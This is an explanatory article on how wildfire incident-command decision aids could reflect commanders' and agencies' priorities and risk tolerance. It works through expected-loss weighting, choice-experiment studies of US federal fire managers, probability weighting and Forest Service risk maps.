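# Aligning incident-command decision aids with commanders' priorities and risk tolerance

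## What incident commanders decide and what a decision aid must know

An incident commander is in charge of the response to an emergency such as a wildfire, a chemical spill or a crash with dozens of casualties. The commander sets objectives, approves tactics and decides where people and equipment go, often before the basic facts are in. A decision aid is software that helps a person decide by providing information or by ranking or recommending courses of action. Some aids only map where a fire may spread. Others rank the options, and any ranking depends on a view of which harms are worse and how much danger is acceptable in avoiding them. Aligning a decision aid means making that view match the view of the people for whom the commander acts. One obstacle is that emergency services mostly write their priorities in words, while ranking software works with numbers.

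### Who commands and who sets the strategy

Responders in the United States work under the Incident Command System, a standard way of organizing people at the scene of any kind of emergency. The organization grows with the incident. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), the handbook of the federal wildfire agencies, ranks wildfires from type 5, the least complex, to type 1. Every wildfire has an incident commander, even a type 5 fire, which may occupy two to six firefighters for a few hours. At larger fires the commander adds section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance. When several agencies have jurisdiction, they can form a unified command, in which their commanders share one post, agree on objectives and issue a single plan.

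The commander does not choose the strategy alone. In federal wildfire management, an official called the agency administrator sets it, then gives the commander a delegation of authority, a document stating objectives, priorities and constraints. In the Forest Service, the administrator holds decision-making authority for a unit of land. The Interior Department created the U.S. Wildland Fire Service in January 2026, and the service's *United States Wildland Fire Service Transition Guidance* (2026) moved authority over Interior's fires from the bureaus that manage the land. Interior's agency administrators are now fire chiefs. The land bureaus must still approve wildfire decisions alongside them, so two officials sign who have different jobs and may value habitat differently.

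Agency administrators sign their decisions in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), the web-based system federal agencies use to analyze wildfires and document decisions. A fire needs a published decision there once it escapes the first crews sent to it. The incident commander's objectives and tactics must then be consistent with the latest published decision and the administrator's delegation of authority. For smaller fires, the delegation can be a standing letter. Teton Interagency Fire's *2026 Incident Commander Delegation of Authority for Initial Attack*, which covers national forest and park land in Wyoming, gives commanders authority to manage fires within the law, agency policy and the administrator's direction.

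A decision aid therefore serves an incident commander whose choices others have already narrowed but who still has much to decide. The commander can send crews to fight the flame front itself, which the National Interagency Fire Center calls a direct strategy, or have them work at a distance from it to steer or contain the fire, which is an indirect strategy. The commander also has to decide which houses get an engine and when a crew should leave.

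### What the order of priorities leaves open

Emergency services usually rank their priorities in the same order. *Overall Priorities*, a training page from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, puts life safety first, then stabilizing the incident (keeping it from getting worse), then preserving property. Federal wildfire policy also makes human life the "single, overriding priority". Below that, it ranks communities, other property, and natural and cultural resources according to the values to be protected, human health and safety, and the cost of protection. Once responders are committed to an incident, they become the highest value to be protected.

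Agencies do not apply these priorities as a strict ranking. If they did, any reduction in danger to life, however slight, would outrank any amount of property, which philosophers call a lexical ordering. No crew could ever defend an empty house, since even the drive there carries some chance of a fatal accident. FEMA warns that the priorities are not a set of steps and that responders often pursue them at the same time. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026), agency head Thomas Schultz writes that the safety of firefighters and the public is always first, and in the next sentence puts every unplanned fire on national forest land under a full suppression strategy.

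These two instructions need not conflict. "Safety first" can mean that crews must remove every danger they can without abandoning the objective. Someone must then accept or refuse the danger that remains. The National Interagency Fire Center acknowledges that zero risk is not achievable in fire operations and leaves fire personnel to determine the acceptable level. *Decision Making for Wildfires* (Taber, Elenz and Langowski, 2013), a federal guide to managing risk at wildfires, makes accepting this residual risk an explicit part of the decision.

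Fire departments have a well-known rule for deciding how much risk to accept. In Phoenix's version, firefighters will risk their lives a lot, in a calculated manner, to save savable lives, a little to save savable property, and not at all for lives or property already lost. Fire Engineering's *Rules of Engagement* dates the Phoenix rule to 1986. Similarly, London Fire Brigade commanders and firefighters accept more risk when the potential benefit is greater, and they reserve high-risk work for saving life or preventing a rapid and significant escalation.

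The rule improves on the bare order of priorities because it ties the acceptable risk to what could be saved. Under it, nobody should enter a burning building to save a structure that is already lost. The rule is harder to apply when property can still be saved and firefighters may take "a little" risk. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Incident Commanders* define limited risk as a line beyond which firefighters may not be exposed to unsafe conditions, but give no figure for where that line is. In these cases, a commander usually weighs a better chance of saving a house against a slightly higher chance of a firefighter's death. Few would dispute the maxim in Firehouse's *Safety 101* that no property is worth the life of a firefighter, but it describes trading a house for a certain death, which commanders almost never do.

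An experienced commander can work with a phrase like "a little", but a program that scores options needs someone to turn it into a quantity. Even a language model that gives recommendations in plain prose, without explicit weights for each harm, favors some trades between harms over others, whether or not anyone chose them. There is still a reasonable case for leaving risk tolerance vague, because a figure fixed in an office may not suit a fire that nobody foresaw. The National Interagency Fire Center describes its own doctrine as general guidance that requires judgment in application.

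### Forecast, priorities and risk tolerance

The Phoenix rule combines three judgments. Calling a building savable is a forecast of what will probably happen under each course of action. Ranking lives above property expresses priorities, the relative weights a decision-maker gives to different harms. "A lot" and "a little" express risk tolerance, which is how much chance of a bad outcome a decision-maker accepts in return for a better expected result. Taber and colleagues define risk itself as a function of values, hazards and probability, which is sensible for a person thinking through a fire. When designing software, it helps to keep these elements separate because different people are competent to supply them. A fire behavior analyst can say how likely the flames are to reach a ridge, but that expertise gives the analyst no special authority on how many houses justify a given danger to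 a crew.

The usual way to combine a forecast with priorities is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. An invented example shows how much the result depends on the priorities. A wildfire threatens five empty homes worth $1 million in total, and they will either all burn or all survive. If the crew attacks the fire directly, there is a 10% chance of losing the homes and a 1.2% chance that a firefighter dies. If the crew falls back to a safer position, the chance of losing the homes rises to 30% and the chance of a death drops to 0.2%.

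Direct attack has an expected property loss of $0.1 million, against $0.3 million for falling back, but it adds one percentage point of fatality risk. To add the two kinds of harm, the software needs a weight *V* for a firefighter's life, in millions of dollars. The total is then 0.1 + 0.012*V* for direct attack and 0.3 + 0.002*V* for falling back. The two totals are equal when *V* is 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or 20.

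| Weight on a firefighter's life | Direct attack: total expected loss | Falling back: total expected loss | Option with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.22 million | $0.32 million | Direct attack |
| $20 million | $0.34 million | $0.34 million | Neither |
| $30 million | $0.46 million | $0.36 million | Falling back |

The advice changes when the weight on a death passes $20 million, even though the fire is the same. Many people dislike the idea of such a figure, but it represents how much property a decision-maker would give up to make a death somewhat less likely, not a price at which anyone could buy a life. A commander who declines to name a figure but accepts the forecast, aims for the lowest expected loss and orders the direct attack has still acted as though the weight were no more than $20 million.

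A change in the forecast can reverse the advice just as easily. Suppose the wind eases and the chance of a death in the direct attack falls from 1.2% to 0.7%. The extra risk from attacking is now half a percentage point, and the break-even weight doubles to $40 million. A commander with a weight of $30 million would switch from falling back to attacking without having changed any opinion about the worth of lives or houses. A commander who rejects a recommendation may therefore disagree with the forecast or with the weights, and each disagreement needs a different fix. Better weather data will not help if the disagreement is about the weights. If the screen shows only the recommended option, the commander cannot tell whether the forecast or the weights are the source of the disagreement.

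The example also covers too short a period. Schultz's letter calls for an aggressive response to keep unwanted fires small, and one argument for this is that a fire left to grow can endanger more people later. If falling back today means crews face a larger fire for another week, 0.2% understates the danger of falling back. A forecast that stops at the end of the shift would bias the comparison toward caution, and adjusting the weights could not properly correct that.

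Risk tolerance is a separate matter, which a second invented example illustrates with only property at stake. A commander can stop a fire by burning off a strip of land in its path, which will certainly destroy $2 million in barns and timber. The commander can instead wait at a river, where the fire will probably die without destroying anything but has a 10% chance of crossing and destroying $20 million of the same kinds of property. The expected loss is $2 million in both cases, so a program that minimizes expected loss ranks them equally. A cautious commander prefers the certain loss, while a bolder colleague might wait, even if they agree on every probability and on the value of every barn.

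Software can represent such caution by giving large losses disproportionate weight. One simple way is to square each loss before multiplying it by its probability. With losses in millions of dollars, the certain loss of 2 scores 4, and the gamble scores 0.1 × 20², or 40. A commander with these preferences would accept a certain loss of up to about $6.3 million, the square root of 40, to avoid the gamble. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and another formula would give another figure, but the software has to get some such formula from somewhere.

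How cautious the curve should be depends partly on who bears the loss. A national agency that handles many fires can expect good and bad luck to even out, which is a reason to use plain expected loss where only property is at stake. A small town that could lose most of its buildings in an afternoon can't rely on that averaging. Officials also bear some risk themselves. Taber and colleagues remark that wildfire decisions may be the most critical, and most criticized, of an agency administrator's career. An official who expects blame for a disaster but little credit for a successful gamble may be more cautious than either the agency or the town would want.

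### When people follow the advice, and how others check it later

A badly chosen weight can do more damage if commanders don't check every recommendation against their own judgment, and they may not. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. In the example of the five homes, a commander might order the direct attack because the software recommends it, although a lookout has just reported a change in the wind. The commander might also overlook a resident who stayed behind because the software listed all the houses as empty. Agreeing with the software after an adequate check is not automation bias, since the software may have the better forecast. Where commanders commonly skip that check, the software's weights become the agency's policy in practice, even if its written policy differs.

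An audit later examines what a tool recommended, what information and priorities it used, and what people did with the recommendation. Results alone are a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. In the same example, a commander who rightly falls back will still lose all five homes 30% of the time, and one who wrongly attacks will nearly always bring everyone back safely. Taber and colleagues therefore want the analysis and reasons recorded at the time, so that nobody later judges the decision only by its outcome or by facts that emerged afterwards.

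Federal agencies keep much of this record. A published WFDSS decision documents the strategic direction, ratings of risk and complexity, the estimated cost and the agencies that concurred, and the system also holds the rationale. The U.S. Wildland Fire Service treats all of Interior's wildfire incident records as permanent. The agency administrator evaluates the commander's team mainly against the delegation of authority and the WFDSS decision. However, the National Interagency Fire Center's list of what a decision documents does not include how much danger to crews is acceptable to prevent a given amount of property damage. An auditor could learn from such a record that officials judged the risk high and proceeded, but not how much property they thought would justify that risk.

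### Whose priorities count

So far the weights have belonged to "a decision-maker", but there is a dispute about who that should be. One candidate is the commander, since commanders see the ground and are responsible for their crews. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's command philosophy, a competent subordinate at the point of decision may understand a situation more clearly than a distant superior. Commanders are also more likely to trust an aid that works from their own priorities. But two commanders with different weights would then receive different advice about identical houses, and a homeowner could fairly ask why the outcome depended on who was on duty.

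The agency has the stronger formal claim, since the commander acts under its delegation, but its priorities reach the commander as prose. The *Sample Delegation of Authority* (2011), a model letter for a fire in Colorado, begins its list of considerations with firefighter and public safety, then minimizing environmental damage, then the cultural features that need protection, and gives no weights. Agency priorities also change. In 2013, Taber and colleagues described a policy under which managers would put out some fires at the smallest possible size and let others burn under supervision to benefit the land. As of 2026, both the Forest Service and the Interior Department default to full suppression. Software fitted to managers' choices under the older policy would reproduce priorities that the leadership has since replaced.

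The public owns much of what burns and pays for the response, but its members disagree with one another and no one can poll them during a fire, so officials stand in for them. The agency administrator's representative brings political, social and economic concerns to the commander, resource advisors speak for watersheds, wildlife and archaeological sites, and the Forest Service now plans to assign liaisons to deal with ranchers. These people can tell a commander that something matters, but they have no agreed way to say how much it matters compared with added danger to a crew.

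Firefighters also deserve a say in how much risk to accept, because they face the danger. Taber and colleagues allow for this. People at a lower level may refuse the risk that remains in a plan, and if no one can reduce it to an acceptable level, the decision goes back up for reconsideration. A crew's refusal may reflect a different forecast, different priorities or a lower tolerance for risk, and an aid that logs it only as non-compliance would lose that information. Researchers have begun to measure such preferences directly by asking US wildfire managers to choose between hypothetical strategies. Meanwhile, tools that rank fires or assign crews to them already use weights that people chose.

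## Measuring priorities: a choice experiment with US wildfire managers

A choice experiment infers how much weight people give to different priorities from the choices they make, so they don't have to state the weights themselves. Researchers describe a few courses of action that differ in listed features, ask people to pick one, and repeat this with other combinations. Economists have long used the method to estimate what people would pay for environmental improvements. *Estimating US federal wildland fire managers’ preferences toward competing strategic suppression objectives* (Calkin, Venn and colleagues, 2012) applied it to the officials who manage wildfires on US federal land.

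### From choices to weights

The method assumes that people pick the option with the highest utility, the economist's term for how desirable someone finds an option. Researchers can observe only part of it, so they write utility as *U* = *S* + *ε*. *S* is a score built from the listed features, and *ε* is a random term covering everything else that sways the person. Economists call this a random utility model. The score is usually a weighted sum:

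*S* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is the amount of one feature, such as the cost in millions of dollars, and each *b* is that feature's weight.

Because of the random term, the model predicts how often people will choose an option, not which one a given person will choose. Under a standard assumption about how *ε* varies, the probability of choosing the first of three options is:

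*P*₁ = exp(*S*₁) ÷ [exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂) + exp(*S*₃)]

This is the conditional logit model. A computer searches for the weights that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Suppose the model's estimated weights are 0.4 for each $1 million of expected home value saved and −0.1 for each $1 million spent. One strategy saves $1 million more than another but costs $2 million more. Its score is 0.2 higher (0.4 − 0.2), and the model predicts that 55% of managers will choose it. If the extra cost rises to $4 million, the scores tie and the model predicts an even split. That break-even figure is the ratio of the two weights, 0.4 ÷ 0.1. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one thing people will give up for one more unit of another. The weights have no natural unit, so a decision aid would mostly need the ratios.

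### The 2009 survey

In March 2009 Calkin and colleagues emailed a survey to 2,054 managers in the Forest Service, the National Park Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Bureau of Indian Affairs. They received 583 completed surveys (28.4%), 85% of them from the Forest Service. About 38% of respondents were agency administrators and another 38% worked in fire suppression or fuels. Most of the rest probably had advanced fire training. The published results compare administrators with all other respondents but do not report incident commanders separately.

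Each respondent saw three imaginary fires burning in extreme fire weather. For each fire, a map like those in WFDSS showed the areas that the fire had a 75% or a 25% chance of reaching within 14 days if nobody fought it. Those areas contained a cluster of homes and a highly valued watershed. Residents had already left, so only the lives of people fighting the fire were at risk. Each fire had four choice sets of three strategies, for a total of 12 choice sets per person.

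| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Homes at risk | 5 or 30, worth $200,000 each on average |
| Chance that an unfought fire reaches the homes | 25% or 75% |
| Chance that an unfought fire reaches the watershed | 25% or 75% |
| Likely severity of fire in the watershed | Moderate or high |
| Strategy protects the homes | Yes or no |
| Strategy protects the watershed | Yes or no |
| Chance that the protection succeeds | 50%, 75% or 90% |
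| Time in aircraft | 50, 100 or 1,000 person-hours |
| Time on the fire line | 0, 100 or 3,000 person-days |
| Duration of the fire | Under 14 days or over 30 days |
| Cost | $0.2, $0.5, $2, $4, $8 or $15 million |

Some choice sets included a monitoring strategy, in which crews watch the fire without trying to contain it. Monitoring protected neither the homes nor the watershed, but it had the lowest cost and exposed personnel the least.

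To analyze the answers, the researchers combined several features into one. For homes, they multiplied the number at risk by the average value, the chance that the fire would reach them and the chance that protection would succeed. If a fire has a 75% chance of reaching 30 homes with an average value of $0.2 million, a strategy with a 90% chance of protecting them saves 30 × $0.2 million × 0.75 × 0.9, or $4.05 million, of expected home value. This calculation assumes that managers take each probability at face value.

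### Expected and preferred strategies

For every choice set, managers answered twice, choosing an expected strategy and a preferred one. The expected strategy was the one that best met the expectations of the community, agency leaders and politicians and complied with federal policy. The preferred strategy was the one they thought would give the best long-term results if they ignored those expectations. The two sets of answers produced different weights.

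| Change in the strategy | Weight in expected answers | Weight in preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million more expected home value saved | 0.881 | 0.404 |
| Watershed saved from high-severity fire | 1.225 | 0.570 |
| Watershed saved from moderate-severity fire | 0.783 | 0.037* |
| One more person-hour in aircraft | −0.0004 | 0.0001* |
| One more person-day on the fire line | 0.000047 | −0.000008* |
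| One more day of fire | −0.026 | −0.007 |
| $1 million more in cost | 0.086 | −0.104 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A higher cost made managers more likely to choose a strategy when they were picking what others expected of them, but less likely when they were picking what they preferred. Their choices also differed for monitoring, which they picked as the expected strategy in 6.4% of the choice sets that offered it and as their preferred strategy in 33.9%. Since each set had three options, 33.9% is about what random picking would produce. Managers therefore seemed to treat monitoring as an ordinary option when choosing for themselves, but thought that almost nobody above or around them would accept it.

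The preferred answers also imply that managers would spend almost $4 million of federal money to save $1 million of expected home value (0.404 divided by 0.104). At that rate, the strategy that saves $4.05 million of expected home value would justify spending nearly $16 million, although all 30 homes together are worth only $6 million. Calkin and colleagues regard this as overinvestment, but grant that a home can be worth more than its market price. Managers would also spend about $5.4 million to save the watershed from high-severity fire, but only about $350,000 to save it from moderate fire, which can benefit a forest. These amounts can't be calculated from the expected answers, because the model fitted to them treats spending as a benefit rather than a cost.

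One possible reason managers expect to choose the more expensive strategy is that they often pay for firefighting from emergency funds, so a costly fire takes little from their own programs. Heavy spending also gives them some protection from blame if a fire escapes, because they can show that they made every effort to stop it. The highest cost in the survey, $15 million, may also have been too low to worry anyone.

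The preferred answers are harder to build into software because they followed a less consistent pattern. The same model fit them much less well, with a pseudo-*R*² (a measure of fit) of 0.04, against 0.15 for the answers about agency expectations. Managers may agree about what the agency expects but differ in what they want, or they may have found it hard to answer in two roles at once. In either case, the average preferred weights may describe few managers. Agency administrators, who set the strategy, gave more weight to homes and less to severe fire in the watershed than the other respondents did. The administrators' two sets of answers were also closer together.

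### Danger to crews

Federal policy puts human life first, but danger to personnel had little effect on these choices. In the expected answers, an extra 3,000 person-days on the fire line raised the odds that a manager would choose a strategy by about 15%, other things equal, while more time in aircraft lowered them. In the preferred answers, neither kind of exposure had a detectable effect.

A rough conversion turns the aviation weight into a dollar value on a life, which a decision aid could use. In the expected answers, managers would give up $1 million of expected home value to avoid about 2,340 person-hours in aircraft. *Identifying risk preferences among wildfire managers and the consequences for incident management* (Hand, Calkin and Thompson, 2014) gives the Forest Service's historical average as 4.8 deaths per 100,000 flight hours. If each person-hour carried that risk, the weight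 on a life would be about $9 million, and it would be higher if several people shared each aircraft. In the earlier example of the five homes, the advice changed at $20 million, so a decision aid using $9 million would send the crew to attack the fire directly. Weights based on the preferred answers would not lead it to hold anyone back either.

These results do not show that managers care so little about their crews, because the survey gave no estimate of how many deaths each strategy might cause. It stated that 153 federal fire personnel had died on duty between 2000 and 2007, 40 of them in aviation accidents, and that flying was riskier than working on the ground. Calkin and colleagues suggest that managers may see accidents as preventable by safety rules, no matter how long crews are exposed. They also point to a Canadian study by Tutsch and colleagues (2010), in which potential loss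 of life was the most important factor. That study stated the threat to life directly and included residents.

### How managers weigh probabilities

Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making*, reanalyzed the expected answers without assuming that managers take probabilities at face value. They used a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec that converts a stated probability *p* into the weight π that a person gives it in a decision:

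π(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the stated probability. As γ falls toward 0, the weights for all probabilities between 0 and 1 approach about 0.37. For the probability that fire would reach the homes, the estimated γ was about 0.2.

For a 25% chance, the negative of the natural logarithm is 1.386. Raising that to the power 0.2 gives 1.07, and exp(−1.07) is about 0.34. For a 75% chance, the same steps give 0.288, then 0.78, then about 0.46. Managers therefore chose as though 25% were 34% and 75% were 46%, treating a fire that was three times as likely to reach the homes as only about a third more likely.

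The number of homes also had a muted effect. Losing 30 homes counted as only 1.27 times as bad as losing five, although six times as many families would lose a house. A cautious formula that squares losses would make it 36 times as bad, so the managers departed from expected loss in the opposite direction. Because the two distortions compound, leaving 30 homes unprotected when the fire has a 75% chance of reaching them weighed, by these estimates, only 1.7 times as much as leaving five unprotected at 25%, although the expected loss is 18 times as large. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues conclude that managers respond too strongly to low-risk fires, which endangers crews for small gains and ties up resources that other fires may need.

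Managers paid much more attention to whether their own efforts would work than to whether the fire would reach the homes. For the chance of successfully protecting homes, γ was 1.43, which turns 50%, 75% and 90% into about 0.55, 0.85 and 0.96. One explanation is that people tend to ignore what the options have in common. All three strategies in a choice set faced the same fire, with the same chance of reaching the homes, but their chances of success could differ. Managers may also have trusted one kind of probability more than the other.

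The survey used only two burn probabilities, 25% and 75%, so the estimated curve is extrapolated outside that range, including for rare disasters. For the watershed, managers preferred a 50% chance of success to a 75% chance, which suggests that some of them misread the question or used a rule the model did not capture. The probability-weighting model generally failed to converge when the researchers fitted it to the preferred answers, so it remains unclear whether managers would weigh probabilities the same way when free of outside expectations.

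### One survey, opposite signs for cost

The two analyses produced cost weights with opposite signs. From the same expected answers, Calkin and colleagues estimated a weight of +0.086 per $1 million, and Wibbenmeyer and colleagues estimated −0.036. If two strategies differ only in cost, with one at $0.2 million and the other at $15 million, the model predicts that 78% of managers will choose the expensive one under the first weight and 37% under the second.

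The likely reason is that the models handle protection differently. The first assumes that protecting homes appeals to managers in proportion to the expected value saved. If managers give a lot of credit for protecting even a few homes at modest risk, that model leaves part of the appeal unexplained. If the costlier strategies in the survey also tended to offer more protection, the weight on cost would include this unexplained appeal, and managers would seem to prefer higher cost for its own sake. The later analysis also included a model with a separate weight for each combination of risk and success. In that model, too, cost was a disadvantage, and the model fitted the answers better, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.19 against 0.15.

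The negative sign is therefore more believable. The evidence that managers actively favor expensive strategies is weak, but there is better evidence that outside expectations make them less careful with money, because Calkin and colleagues found that difference by fitting one model to both sets of answers.

Even the more believable estimate is not usable as a price. The later model implies that managers would spend about $50 million for a 90% chance of protecting five homes, worth $1 million in total, from a fire with a 25% chance of reaching them. That is more than three times the highest cost in the survey. The estimate is this high mainly because cost had little effect on managers' choices, and the calculation divides by that small effect. A developer who copies a single weight from a published table into a decision aid also adopts the assumptions of the model behind it. Before using any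 of these weights, the developer should run the whole formula on ordinary fires and ask managers whether they would accept the results.

### Wording, habit and experience

After the 2009 survey, Forest Service leaders placed more emphasis on weighing crews' exposure against the potential benefits of suppression. A later survey tested whether managers had absorbed this message. Wibbenmeyer, Hand and Calkin (2012), in *Preliminary results from a survey of U.S. Forest Service wildfire managers' attitudes*, reported that managers had, but that their sensitivity to danger depended on how the researchers presented it.

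In this survey, managers chose between fighting a fire with moderate resources and monitoring it. Monitoring usually meant less flying and lower costs, but it could go badly wrong. The stated chance of a good outcome varied from 70% to 99.5%. The survey described the danger to aircrews as hours of flying for half the managers and as expected deaths per 1,000 incidents for the other half. Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management*, found that information about deaths generally led managers to choose strategies with a lower risk of aviation fatalities. It also made them distort probabilities more.

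The earlier paper by Hand and colleagues divides the respondents into two classes. Among those who saw flying hours, γ was about 0.17 in one class and 0.70 in the other. Suppose monitoring has a 99.5% chance of going well and otherwise leads to the worst possible results. Compared with fighting the fire, it would then average about 16 flying hours instead of 50, and slightly less in combined damage and costs. But a manager in the first class would treat the 0.5% chance of the worst results as if it were about 34%, and a manager in the second as if it were about 2.4%. Managers with degrees were more likely to be in the second class, though the data cannot show whether education was the cause.

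These distortions make outcomes worse even by the managers' own weights. In the group that saw flying hours, choices that minimized expected loss would have led to 2.6 aviation deaths per 1,000 fires. The modeled choices led to between 3.6 and 4.1, depending on education, an increase of roughly 40 to 60%. Property damage and suppression costs also rose. The paper's text gives the same range of increases for the group that saw expected deaths, but its table shows a smaller one, from 2.7 to between 3.1 and 3.3. All these deaths are hypothetical, because the fires were imaginary and the researchers chose the probabilities.

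Wording alone can also reverse a choice. Wilson, Winter and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Wildfire Events*, asked 206 Forest Service line officers and incident command staff about a fire threatening 100 homes. Some chose between saving 25 homes for certain and taking a 25% chance of saving all 100, otherwise saving none. Others saw the same options described as losses, with 75 homes sure to burn or a 75% chance of losing all 100. The odds of choosing the sure option were about 18 times higher when the question described homes saved. The researchers call this loss aversion. Whether the managers' own homes were in danger made no detectable difference.

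The same study found what it calls a status quo bias. In a wilderness fire that threatened neither people nor private property, the odds of choosing suppression were about 35 times higher among managers who said they usually suppressed such fires. Only 19 people were in that group, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 7 and 170. The result doesn't prove that habit overrides judgment, because someone who suppresses fires for good reasons would also make the same choice again.

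In a third scenario, managers had to trade the risk of a catastrophic fire within a year against the risk over ten years. Most favored reducing the near-term risk, except when the goal was a healthy ecosystem. Many explained that they could act later to prevent future fires. That reasoning is sound only if the agency does act later and doesn't postpone the work each time a new fire starts.

More recently, Huang (2022), in *Economics of wildfire suppression*, measured risk tolerance among incident commanders themselves. In laboratory tasks, commanders from Alberta Wildfire, the Canadian province's firefighting agency, took about as much risk as typical experimental subjects. Those with more operational deployments tended to be less risk-averse. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues had found that managers with more years in fire were more likely to choose suppression in the wilderness scenario.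 The two results can both be true, because a laboratory gamble does not expose a commander to a town's anger. They suggest that a general test of risk tolerance would poorly predict how someone will manage a fire.

### Copying the patterns or correcting them

A developer could fit a decision aid to choices like these so that its advice resembles what an experienced manager would do. Maguire and Albright observe that forest agencies' fire decisions often seem too risk-averse for the agencies' own goals of restoring ecosystems and protecting habitats, water and timber. They attribute such decisions to mental shortcuts. An aid fitted to managers' choices would reproduce the effects of these shortcuts, and to correct for them the developer would need a standard for judging which decisions are right.

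Those who favor copying can object that the usual standard, expected loss, is not neutral. In the home calculations it values a house at its market price and treats losing 30 homes as six times as bad as losing five. Residents might disagree, and Wibbenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether managers' departures from expected loss reflect what society wants. The managers' weak response to burn probabilities may also be a reasonable distrust of forecasts. *Uncertainty and Probability in Wildfire Management Decision Support* (Thompson, Calkin and colleagues, 2017) describes gaps in the theory of how fire spreads and in knowledge of its effects on plants and soil. The chance that a strategy will succeed is even harder to estimate. A manager who has seen fires spread farther than forecast has reason to treat a 25% chance as higher than 25%.

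There is also a practical argument that managers may ignore an aid that contradicts them. One participant told Wilson and colleagues that line officers who come to depend on decision trees should give up the job. Others said that a chart would not change their minds. Managers might at least consider an aid that starts from their own way of choosing.

The argument for correcting managers' choices rather than copying them begins with the experiment by Hand and colleagues, who kept the managers' weights on deaths, damage and money and removed only their distorted probabilities and aversion to risk. Modeled deaths, damage and costs all fell, so copying the managers would have served none of their goals on average. Copying could still be defended on the grounds that a cautious person knowingly accepts worse average results to avoid the worst ones. That defense suits a single town better than a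 national agency, where the extra deaths add up.

The effects of wording are even harder to defend. If the same manager might choose differently depending on whether a question mentions homes saved or homes lost, software has no single preference to copy. The developer's choice of wording would determine what the software recommends, probably without the developer noticing. The gap between expected and preferred answers raises a similar difficulty. Software fitted to the expected answers would build in pressures that managers said they would rather resist. Software fitted to the preferred answers would recommend more monitoring than federal agencies now allow under full suppression. The manager would then be blamed if the fire escaped, and one of Wilson and colleagues' participants remarked that a single failure wipes out 10,000 pats on the back.

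The case for correction is strongest for probabilities. If managers doubt a forecast, the aid should use a less confident forecast and make the doubt explicit. Building in a γ of 0.2 would discount good and bad forecasts equally, and would keep doing so after the forecasts improved. The relative weights on homes and watersheds are different, because caring more about homes is not a calculation error. Someone with the authority to do so has to choose those weights, whether in a workshop, as the Forest Service has done, or by matching the aid to the individual, as a US defense research program has tried with medics. The 2009 survey can inform that choice for homes and watersheds, but its answers about danger to crews were too weak and inconsistent to supply a weight.

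Changing how decision aids display information could remove some distortions without overruling managers. Wilson and colleagues propose that the aids show each strategy's likely results as both gains and losses, and show short-term risks beside long-term ones. For example, a manager would read that a plan saves 25 homes and loses 75. Their experiment showed each participant only one of those descriptions, so it did not test which option managers would choose after seeing both.

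## Risk maps and structured discussion in the US Forest Service

Forest Service officials already assign numbers to the importance of homes, watersheds and habitat. They give incident commanders maps of where fire could cause harm and where crews might stop it, along with a procedure for discussing strategy. They don't use the numbers to prescribe a strategy, which the agency administrator and the commander still choose. This approach leaves more to human judgment than software that ranks options, but the maps also reflect decisions about priorities, and a commander may not know who made them.

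### Calculating expected loss across a landscape

A quantitative wildfire risk assessment estimates how much harm or benefit fire is likely to bring to each part of a landscape. *A wildfire risk assessment framework for land and resource management* (Scott, Thompson and Calkin, 2013) sets out the method, and the USDA Forest Service reports that results exist for many regions of the country. Analysts divide the landscape into small cells and estimate each cell's chance of fire, the effect fire would have on whatever is there, and how much that effect matters.

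Analysts estimate the chance of fire with computer simulations that vary the weather. The simulations give a burn probability for each of several intensity levels, usually expressed as flame lengths. Scott and Thompson's *Emerging Concepts in Wildfire Risk Assessment and Management* describes two simulators. FSim covers a complete fire season and suits planning, while FSPro projects the spread of a fire that is already burning.

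Experts describe the effect of fire on a resource with a response function, which states how much value the resource gains or loses at each fire intensity. In an illustration by Scott and colleagues, infrastructure loses 50% of its value when flames are under 2 feet long and all of it when they exceed 12 feet. Habitat that depends on fire gains 60% from the shortest flames but loses 40% when flames reach 8 to 12 feet. Such figures often rest on expert judgment. A US Geological Survey study, *Variability and consistency in wildfire susceptibility* (2026), examines how consistent they are across assessments.

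The expected net value change for one resource in one cell is:

E(NVC) = Σᵢ BPᵢ × NVCᵢ

BPᵢ is the probability of fire at intensity level *i*, and NVCᵢ is the percentage gain or loss at that level. Scott and colleagues compare two cells that each have a 1.55% chance of burning in a year. In the cell where short flames are more likely, the expected change is −1.00 for infrastructure and +0.41 for habitat. In the cell where long flames are more likely, it is −1.21 for infrastructure and −0.21 for habitat, so the habitat is expected to gain in one cell and lose in the other despite the equal chance of fire.

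To combine different resources, analysts give each one a relative importance weight, RI, and divide it by the resource's relative extent, RE, which is the number of cells it covers. Without that division, a resource that covers a large area would dominate the total. The weighted result for a cell adds up all the resources *j* found there:

E(wNVC) = Σⱼ (RIⱼ ÷ REⱼ) × E(NVC)ⱼ

Suppose a fire threatens a neighborhood and a watershed that supplies a town. Both cover the same number of cells, so their extent doesn't affect the comparison.

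| | Short flames | Medium flames | Long flames | Expected net value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood: chance of burning | 10% | 6% | 4% | |
| Neighborhood: effect on homes | −20 | −60 | −100 | −9.6 |
| Watershed: chance of burning | 10% | 20% | 15% | |
| Watershed: effect on water supply | +10 | −20 | −60 | −12.0 |

The neighborhood's figure is (0.10 × −20) + (0.06 × −60) + (0.04 × −100), or −9.6. If homes have a weight of 100 and the water supply has a weight of 75, the weighted scores are −960 for the neighborhood and −900 for the watershed, so the neighborhood appears to be at greater risk. If the water supply has a weight of 90 instead, the watershed's score falls to −1,080 and the order reverses. The two scores are equal when the water supply's weight is 80. A group of officials could easily settle on either 75 or 90, and a commander looking at the finished map could not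 tell that the order depended on that choice.

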